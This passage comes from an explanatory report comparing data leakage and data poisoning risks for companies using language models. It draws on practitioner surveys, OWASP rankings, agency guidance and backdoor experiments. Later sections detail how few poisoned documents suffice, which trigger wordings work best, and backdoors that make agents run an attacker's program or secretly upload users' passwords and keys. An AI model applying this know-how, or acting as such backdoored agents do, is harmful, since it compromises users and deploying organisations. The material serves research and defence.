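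These tools work less well on AI than on email. Cybersecurity Insiders asked whether respondents' software would still detect sensitive data in a document after an employee had told an AI to rewrite it as a generic blog post. Only 8% said yes, 27% said it might if certain keywords survived, 19% weren't sure, and 46% said rewriting usually gets past their filters. 12% could reliably tell whether an employee was using a personal or a corporate account on the same AI service.

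Weak controls seem to make leakage a bigger problem, which supports the ranking. The existence of controls supports it less clearly. Having a tool for a risk is a good reason to spend money there, because the money will probably achieve something, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. If managers worried less about risks they felt able to manage, as financial firms seem to with ransomware, leakage would fall in the ranking as controls improved, and poisoning, which most companies have few defenses against, would rise.

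A better argument for putting leakage first is that ordinary security controls protect against both leakage and poisoning. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collects 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new submissions. Many of them happened because an organisation had not followed established security and privacy practice, and access control might have given some protection against the direct attacks on AI. A company that restricts access to its document store limits both who can steal from it and who can poison it. These restrictions protect only the data the company holds itself.

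### Leaving poisoning to the supplier

A company that rents its model has no access to the training data, while the developer has the expertise and power to change it. Companies already leave the physical security of servers to their cloud provider, and a security manager can argue that poisoned training data should be handled the same way. On this view, managers rank poisoning low because preventing it is someone else's job, even if they consider it harmful.

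This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but if the assistant gives customers wrong answers about their cover, they will complain to the insurer. Customers of cloud services often rely on independent audits to check that a provider does its part, but a developer's training data is much harder to check. At a July 2025 summit on government software supply chains, participants said that the datasets behind AI models are not public and that they were unsure how to work around this, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). A list of what went into each model, similar to the component lists that some software suppliers provide, would be valuable to them. They also worried that AI companies might break their contracts and train on private data, which is a worry about leakage to the supplier.

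All but one of the security operations staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* distrusted the providers of large language models. They mainly expressed this distrust when discussing data leakage, so they may not have had poisoned training data in mind. But it is hard to justify trusting a supplier to keep poisoned text out of a model while not trusting it with one's own logs. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 28% of respondents relied entirely on the vendor's security for AI traffic between machines and did no verification of their own.

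The supplier's responsibility also doesn't cover changes the company makes to the model. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work directly with AI models or data. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. After fine-tuning, neither the supplier nor the company has seen all the training data. If the company downloaded an open model, it may have no contract under which to complain.

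### "No one can access the training samples"

In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, practitioners who called poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach the data, a reason given in 14 replies. Another 9 said that the attack did not apply to their use of AI, and 8 doubted that anyone would bother. Five relied on people who check the data, 5 on some other defence, and 3 thought the attack too hard to carry out.

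How good these reasons are depends on the system. One respondent's organisation used only data from clinical studies it ran itself. To poison that data, an attacker would have to interfere with the studies or break into the organisation's systems. Anyone able to do that could probably steal the patients' records too, so such an organisation is almost certainly right to rank leakage first.

A company can keep its dataset private and still fill it with material from the public web. In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties had no access to their training data. Only 47.1% of that group used no public data, and about 17% took more than half of their training data from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before the company collected it.

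Grosse and colleagues also found that companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). Knowledge of security made no detectable difference. Using less public data therefore looks more like a by-product of how experienced teams work than a deliberate defence.

The reason also does not apply to a model that someone else trained. No outsider can touch the support conversations the insurer uses for fine-tuning, but the model it fine-tunes was trained mostly on web pages that strangers wrote. The 2023 figures probably understate how many companies rely on models trained by others, because Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

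Most of the poisoning studies the researchers reviewed assumed that an attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, which few respondents' systems would allow. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which the usual backdoor attack requires. The researchers suggest that this limited exposure may help explain why so few AI security incidents come to light. These findings are less reassuring if attackers need far less data, as the experiment with 250 documents suggests.

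Respondents who doubted that anyone would bother with such an attack seem to have imagined an attacker with a grudge against their own organisation. But someone who poisons a popular public dataset may never have heard of the insurer. Other people have a much more direct motive, as one incident in the 2022 survey shows.

### What a low count of attacks can show

Of the 139 respondents to the 2022 survey, 24 said that someone or something had got around their AI systems. When asked to describe the most severe case, five described attacks on machine learning. Three were evasion, but two of these involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them intentionally. The other two were poisoning. One respondent gave no detail beyond systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees,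 who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. The employees had legitimate access to the data, so checks on outsiders would not have stopped them.

Of the remaining 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify. Breaches outnumbered poisonings by six to two, which favours the managers' ranking, but that ratio is much smaller than the 52 mentions of data to seven of poisoning. The numbers are very small, and the question probably missed many leaks, since few people would describe an employee pasting a document into a chatbot as getting around an AI system. Chatbots were also much less common at work then, so a count made today would almost certainly include more leaks.

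A low count of poisonings could mean that there are few attacks or that companies notice few of them. If companies noticed and reported half of all data breaches but only one poisoning in 20, six reported breaches and two reported poisonings would mean 12 actual breaches and 40 actual poisonings. If they noticed and reported half of both, the same reports would mean 12 breaches and 4 poisonings. A manager can't tell from the reports alone which case is closer to the truth.

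Poisoning is probably harder to notice than leakage, since a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. It can also look like an ordinary fault. One respondent in the 2022 survey described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one family of malware was so common in the training data that it made the new model worse than the last one. The cause was a badly configured filter. With less investigation, the respondent might have mistaken the fault for an attack.

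Public records don't settle the matter either. Bieringer and colleagues reviewed nine databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and found that most depend on media articles rather than reports from the victims. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), there was still no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. If a company quietly replaced a poisoned model, the incident would probably not appear in any of these databases.

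The manager can fairly object that almost any threat looks serious if we assume its victims never notice. Attackers usually want something, such as money or a rejected claim overturned, so if poisoning were common, investigators should have traced some of the resulting losses to a model by now. This is good evidence that poisoning isn't common, but weaker evidence against rare attacks or backdoors that attackers haven't used yet.

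People who know more about these attacks also tend to take them more seriously. In the 2022 survey, the 40 respondents who had studied attacks on machine learning rated poisoning as more relevant than the other 99 did. Grosse and colleagues admit that the link could run either way, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to study the attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They had only 12 respondents, too few to rely on.

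The 2023 survey asked respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers contained too little information to analyse and left them out of their results.

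## Why researchers and security agencies say integrity attacks are underrated

Managers who rank poisoning low rely mostly on experience, which critics think is a poor guide to an attack that its victims may not notice. A poisoned model's planted errors look like the mistakes language models make anyway, so they can go undetected for months.

### Errors that add up

Suppose an attacker poisons the insurer's assistant so that it wrongly tells customers with one kind of policy that they have no cover for water damage. Ten customers a day get this answer, and each loses $500 on average by not claiming. Together they lose $35,000 if the insurer finds the fault after a week, and $2.75 million if it takes 550 days. The total harm is the number of errors per day, times the average loss per error, times the number of days until somebody notices, so an attack that is harder to spot does more damage.

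A leak can also do lasting damage, because nobody can take back copied data. The calculation above also assumes an attacker who wants many small errors. Someone who only wants one false claim paid would use a backdoor once, and the harm wouldn't grow with time.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks to help developers and security staff set priorities. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that a backdoor is hard to test for. Repair is also slow. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide to the latest list, the owner of a poisoned model cannot patch it and has to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. An insurer that finds an over-shared folder can restrict access to it the same day, but if it finds a backdoor in a rented model, it can only stop using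 the model and wait for the developer to retrain or replace it.

### Attacks that come before the purchase

Most of the controls that companies use against leakage protect data they already hold. These controls don't help if someone poisoned a model's pretraining data a year before the company signed a contract for the model. This concern is central to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. The agencies argue that a model learns how to make decisions from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the decisions.

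The agencies want developers to give customers assurances about the data used to train a model, and they advise caution about any model that comes without them. They also suggest requiring formal certification that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. A developer who had overlooked poisoned documents could still honestly sign that certificate, and there might be few to notice, since researchers in 2025 planted a backdoor with only 250.

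The agencies' advice on detecting problems later has a similar gap. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, they distinguish poisoning from *data drift*, a change in the data a system receives after launch, by noting that drift is gradual. A sudden drop in accuracy may well reveal an attack on a system that keeps learning. But if an assistant already had a backdoor when it was deployed, there is no earlier clean period to compare against.

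The agencies do not treat leakage as a minor problem. The three risks they examine in depth (the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift) all concern data being wrong. Yet five of the ten general practices they recommend, including encryption and secure deletion, mainly keep data secret, and only three mainly protect it from alteration. They list data leaks, corrupted data and compromised models among the results of neglecting these practices. Their definition of data security covers both unauthorised access and unauthorised modification, so they need not rank one above the other.

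### One model, many customers

Bad data can compromise a model, and NSA and its partners point out that it can also compromise every model developers build on that one. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, calls this kind of weakness a "One-to-Many Risk" in a memorandum on data poisoning.

Poisoning of a shared base model matters more to a government than to any one company because it can affect many companies at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year of having a poisoned model. If the attacks are independent, about 10 companies are affected every year, and people in the industry soon hear of cases. If all 1,000 companies use the same base model, and it has a 1% chance per year of being poisoned, then on average nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 are affected in the remaining year. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, but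 with the shared model there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without a single victim. If companies were surveyed then, none would report having experienced the problem.

The insurer's manager can therefore reasonably rank leakage first for the insurer, while an agency that looks after the whole economy has good reason to worry about the shared model. The agencies' sheet is aimed particularly at defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, whose enemies include foreign states. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges policymakers to look beyond chatbot training data to uses such as transport safety and drug discovery, where an error could kill people.

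A popular model is also a more attractive target, because one successful attack reaches many victims. But its developer can afford better security than most of its customers can, and thousands of users may notice odd behaviour that one company would miss.

### Systems that act

When an assistant only answers questions, a person has to act on its errors and may catch them first. If the insurer connects the model to its payment system, an attacker can use a backdoor to move money, for example by putting the trigger in a claim form so that the agent approves the claim.

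Practitioners take this change seriously enough that contributors to OWASP's 2026 list moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, described a shift from models that generate content to agents that can act on their own.

An agent's powers make almost every attack worse, not just poisoning, so they strengthen the case against the ranking less than they first appear to. An attacker who can write in a claim form could also try prompt injection, which doesn't require waiting months for a developer to train on poisoned data. Wilson recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do. If the insurer requires a person to approve every payment above $1,000, that rule limits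 the damage from a poisoned model even if nobody there has thought about poisoning. Such limits help less when the planted error falls within the agent's ordinary work, such as rejecting a valid claim for $300.

### Poisoned data or tampered files

People who think companies underrate integrity attacks differ on which ones worry them most. Some worry mainly about poisoned training data, the focus of much of the agencies' sheet. Others think tampered models and software packages are the more immediate danger. OWASP's contributors lean towards the second view, having ranked supply chain risks one place above data and model poisoning in both 2025 and 2026.

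The supply chain entry covers training data, models from other companies, adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model) and other model files, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP. Attackers could poison, tamper with or replace any of these. HackerDNA says pickle, a common file format, can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the model, and calls it the most reliable way to take control of a computer through a model file.

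Someone who poisons web pages needs no access to the developer or the insurer, and may reach every customer of the resulting model. But they have to wait for a developer to collect the pages and train on them, and the poison may not survive filtering. Publishing a tampered file can be done with skills that criminals already have, and the attack takes effect as soon as a victim loads the file, but it reaches only the people who download it. An insurer that rents its model loads no such file, so poisoned data is probably its larger worry. An insurer that downloads open models has reason to worry about both.

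The defences differ too, so protection against one attack may do little against the other. NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. If the developer publishes a model's hash, the insurer can check that nobody has swapped the file on the way. The hash doesn't reveal poisoned training data, because the developer computes it after the model has been trained on that data.

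OWASP's categories don't cleanly separate data poisoning from model tampering. The supply chain entry includes poisoned data, and the 2025 poisoning entry includes harmful code hidden in model files. The supply chain entry's higher ranking is therefore only rough evidence that practitioners fear tampering more than poisoning.

### Leaks that begin with poisoning

Poisoning can also cause the leakage that managers put first. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone who supplies part of a training set can make the model reveal more about other people's data in it. One of their attacks detects whether a particular person's record was used in training. A model normally treats a typical record about the same whether or not it was trained on it, because it has learned from many similar ones. The attacker adds copies of the record with the wrong label, which push the model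 towards the wrong answer. If the genuine record was also in the training data, it pulls the model back towards the right answer, and the attacker can see the difference.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker must already know the record and learns only that it was in the training data. That can be enough to do harm, since being in a dataset of patients with a certain disease reveals a diagnosis. Generative models give attackers more direct routes to data, such as the backdoors that Vassilev and colleagues count among privacy attacks. OWASP's 2025 entry includes a scenario in which a backdoor lets an attacker copy data out. Malware in a tampered model file could do the same.

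If a poisoned model leaked data, the company would probably record a leak, which could make leakage look more important, and poisoning less important, than they are. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, six respondents described data breaches and two described poisonings. If two of the six breaches had begun with a poisoned model, the counts would have been four each, although nothing in the replies suggests that they did. HackerDNA considers most real leaks mundane, as when software searches a shared drive that should never have held the sensitive document. Many recorded leaks would have to have begun with poisoning to overturn the ranking.

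Some leaks are also classified as poisoning. One example in OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry is users typing in sensitive information that later appears in the model's answers, which most managers would call a leak.

### Where OWASP places leakage and poisoning

OWASP's list is the closest thing to a professional answer to the surveys' question, and its contributors ranked sensitive information disclosure above poisoning in both of the last two editions.

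| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |

Poisoning fell one place only because excessive agency moved above it, and its position relative to disclosure and the supply chain didn't change. The list also doesn't show whether poisoning trails disclosure narrowly or by as much as it does in the surveys, where the gap in the financial sector was 61% to 10%.

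The 2026 edition was the first to compare practitioners' votes with a record of actual incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the votes and the incidents closely agreed on disclosure. This is good evidence for the managers' view, since disclosure ranks high both in what practitioners fear and in what has gone wrong.

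Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This explanation is hard to apply to poisoning, because most of the organisations that Microsoft's researchers interviewed in 2020 lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. If few poisonings are on record, the reason is probably that they are rare or that companies don't notice them, rather than that defences are stopping them.

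### Possible attacks and frequent ones

The main objection to everything above is that it shows what attackers could do but gives little evidence of how often they do it. Researchers publish attacks that work, and the agencies wrote their sheet partly to raise awareness of potential risks. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on its circumstances. CISA, which helped write the sheet, had its own leak in early 2026 with no attacker involved.

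The usual reply is that silent attacks will be under-reported. The incident data behind OWASP's list gives this some support. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, which would probably miss a poisoned model that its owner quietly replaced. Misinformation also ranked near the top in the incident data, although practitioners had voted it near the bottom. A poisoned model's planted errors would look just like misinformation, so a few poisonings could be in that category unrecognised, but ordinary model errors are enough to explain it.

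A lack of reported poisoning is weaker evidence that poisoning is rare when victims seldom notice it. Suppose 100 companies all report that they have never had a poisoned model. If one company in ten had actually had one, the chance of all 100 reporting none would be about 0.6% if half of victims noticed, and 61% if only one in 20 did. If just one company in 1,000 had had one, the chance would be at least 95% in both cases. A manager who initially thought the two poisoning rates equally likely should therefore give the higher one less than a 1% chance if half of victims notice, but about 38% if only one in 20 does.

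## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

How likely someone is to poison a widely used model depends partly on how much text they would have to plant. The 2025 experiment with 250 documents suggested that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, and later experiments mostly support this. Researchers used to state the amount as a share, which implied that the largest models were the safest, because the same share of a bigger dataset is more text. Some attacks need far more than 250 documents, though, and one kind of damage still depends on the share.

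### A fixed share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data. Three of the attacks used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and tried to give the model a general bias, such as a preference for HP printers over Epson ones. All except the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack worked even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

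A poisoning rate of 0.1% was low by the standards of the field, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still counts 5% as low. But at 0.1%, an attacker has to supply a billion tokens for every trillion in the dataset. If success depended on the rate, a developer could force the attacker to supply ten times as much poisoned text by adding clean text until the dataset was ten times as large.

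Zhang and colleagues could not test this in their 2024 experiments because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. A poisoned share of 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and 0.001% was always 1 million. Separating the effect of the share from the effect of the absolute amount required an experiment that kept the amount of poison fixed and varied the amount of clean data.

### The 72 models

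Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments so far, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, at the AI company Anthropic, or at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

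The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double their usual amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every case three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

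Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues copied the gibberish attack from the 2024 experiments because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors only show up after fine-tuning.

They measured it with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) raised to the power −1/*N*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did about as well as if it had guessed among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues had counted anything above 100 as gibberish, which means that a typical token had a probability below 1%.

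Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. By the end of training, the increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor appeared after each model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, although by then the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

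A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. A 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, which is about 155,000 documents, or some 620 times as many. The gap between the two ways of counting grows with the model:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
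|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 520 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | 6.5 million |

The last row uses the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a model of that size.

### Documents or training steps

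Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a published version saved halfway through its training, instead of training models from scratch. They mixed in poisoned examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the attack succeeded about equally often once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

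During training, a model processes examples in groups called batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches of 1,024 poisoned examples, and the backdoor was strong after four batches. By then the model had seen about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250.

Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on how many separate times the model adjusts its weights on poisoned data, though they leave this hypothesis to later work. When they packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the same behaviour. If all 250 of an attacker's documents landed in one batch, the model would adjust its weights for them once, but if they were spread over 250 batches, it would do so 250 times. In a real pretraining run, the poison is spread so thinly that most poisoned documents are the only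 ones in their batch, so the number of documents is nearly the same as the number of adjustments.

It would help explain why the amount of clean data matters so little, provided that the clean batches between poisoned ones don't erase what the model learned from the poison. They probably erase it slowly, because clean text doesn't contain the nonsense trigger and so doesn't contradict it.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. It did so more than 80% of the time once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or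 100,000. That was 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

An insurer that fine-tunes its assistant on 100,000 old support conversations is therefore not much better protected than one that uses 1,000. A customer could open 90 support chats but would write only the questions, while the insurer's staff write the answers, and the poisoned examples in these experiments included both. A contractor who writes or edits the answers could poison the data much more easily.

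For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. With *n* training examples, of which β are poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) is roughly

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

Solving for β gives

β = ln[ ln *n* / ln(0.86 / ASR) ] / ln(1 / 0.86)

To succeed 80% of the time, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples when *n*, the amount of training data, is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. The best formula for the pretraining experiments did not include *n*.

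These formulas show the trend better than the exact number of poisoned examples needed. The published formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, which has rounded coefficients, gives about 35 examples where the experiments needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The number also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each adjustment. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

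### From 13 billion weights to the largest models

The largest model in the 2025 study was far smaller than today's largest, so the constant number might not hold for them. The number may also have grown slowly within the study. At every size 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the minimum could have risen from just above 100 for the smallest dataset (6 billion tokens) to just under 250 for the largest (260 billion). That would be a rise of about 2.5 times while the data grew 43 times. Going from 260 billion tokens to 11 trillion is another 42-fold increase. If the minimum rose by 2.5 times again, an attacker would need about 625 documents, compared with 6.5 million if the attack required 0.1% of the training data. Extrapolating this far is risky, but the number would have to grow much faster than it did in the experiments to become a serious obstacle.

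Larger models may even need less poison, because they learn more from each example. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested 100 poisoned examples on models of several sizes, and the one with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster, although Google's Gemma-2 models seemed to show the opposite trend. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of adapters, a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

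The 2025 result also assumes that all 250 documents reach the training data, because Souly and colleagues put them there directly. A real attacker's pages would first have to be collected from the web and get past the developer's filters, a step that earlier work ignored, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). If one page in 20 got through, the attacker would have to publish 5,000 pages. The 2025 result also covers only pretraining, and fine-tuning on clean data afterwards weakened the backdoors considerably.

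Souly and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that gibberish and a change of language are simple to learn. They left open whether a more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take a harmful action, would need more data.

### Making an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained each one on clean data to do tasks by typing commands into a computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

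At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the strongest version of the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. Its trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's ordinary work. Even in a single try, the largest model issued the command about half the time. A trigger made of rare punctuation marks worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

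The attack nearly disappeared with less poisoned data. Using the punctuation trigger on the largest model, Hu and colleagues got the attack to work on 20.0% of prompts in one run at the 0.1% poisoning rate, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The higher result with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 shows how much chance matters when success rates are this low. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which together covered both triggers and all three model sizes.

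The results fit neither a constant number of poisoned documents nor a constant share of the training data very well. When Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents with the punctuation trigger and gave each model a different amount of clean data, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The poisoned share fell steadily as the models got larger, while success rose and then fell. Each figure comes from a single run, and at the 0.1% poisoning rate, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random starting points had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

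The two studies differ in more than the attack's goal, so they don't establish that running a command takes more than ten times as many poisoned documents as producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the amount in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tested the finished agents, after the clean training that tends to weaken backdoors, while Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

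The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs also depends on how they are written. Hu and colleagues compared documents that showed a conversation in which an assistant obeyed the trigger with documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. At the 0.1% rate, with the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with conversations and 92.7% with statements. The zero success rate for 250 documents therefore applies only to the best design they tested, and a better one might need fewer documents.

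In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor through fine-tuning. Their backdoor makes an agent secretly upload the user's passwords and keys once the system date reaches 2026. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and considered the backdoor installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and installation became common from about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned examples made no consistent difference, and the backdoor failed to install in some runs where nearly half the data was poisoned.

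These results support the 2025 finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed was at least eight times the 50 to 90 examples that switched GPT-3.5-turbo to German. Near the minimum, the outcome also depended largely on chance. Four runs with identical data and nearly identical training error ended with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. However, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their experiment is a weaker test of dilution than the 2025 study, which varied it a hundredfold.

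### Clean data can help the attacker

If the share of poison doesn't matter, adding clean data doesn't hinder the attack, and some experiments suggest it can help. In the *SilentCall* runs, backdoors were more likely to stay hidden when training included at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained this way, 31 activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 met that threshold, and the rest would have been easy to notice.

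Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the backdoor didn't form without clean data. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 number lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poison alone did not have this effect, and 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

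This experiment works because a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself, even when the output is unrelated to the trait, but the effect doesn't depend on that. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with other digits that were labelled correctly. The classifier labelled a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

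They explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, the model predicts the hidden behaviour as *a* × task + *b* × trigger, where "task" and "trigger" are each 1 if present in the example and 0 if absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so any values with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the data. Training then tends to put most of the weight on the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the behaviour doesn't appear when Michael asks for a short story. A clean example contains the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, and the model learns that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

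German answers were most common when 30% of the 30,000 number lists in the training set were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with 19th-century bird names, one model took on an old-fashioned persona in 77.3% of its replies to Michael after training on 600 poisoned examples, but in only 7.7% after training on 100 in a dataset of the same size.

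The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and weaker when Clarke and colleagues added unrelated data. A company's fine-tuning data usually does resemble the poisoned examples closely. If someone planted poisoned conversations among the insurer's support records, the genuine records would have the same format and subject matter, so the model could learn that the trigger is what sets the poisoned ones apart.

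### Damage that does depend on the share

Availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, comes closer to the older assumption. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were identical except that a share ε of one model's training tokens was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

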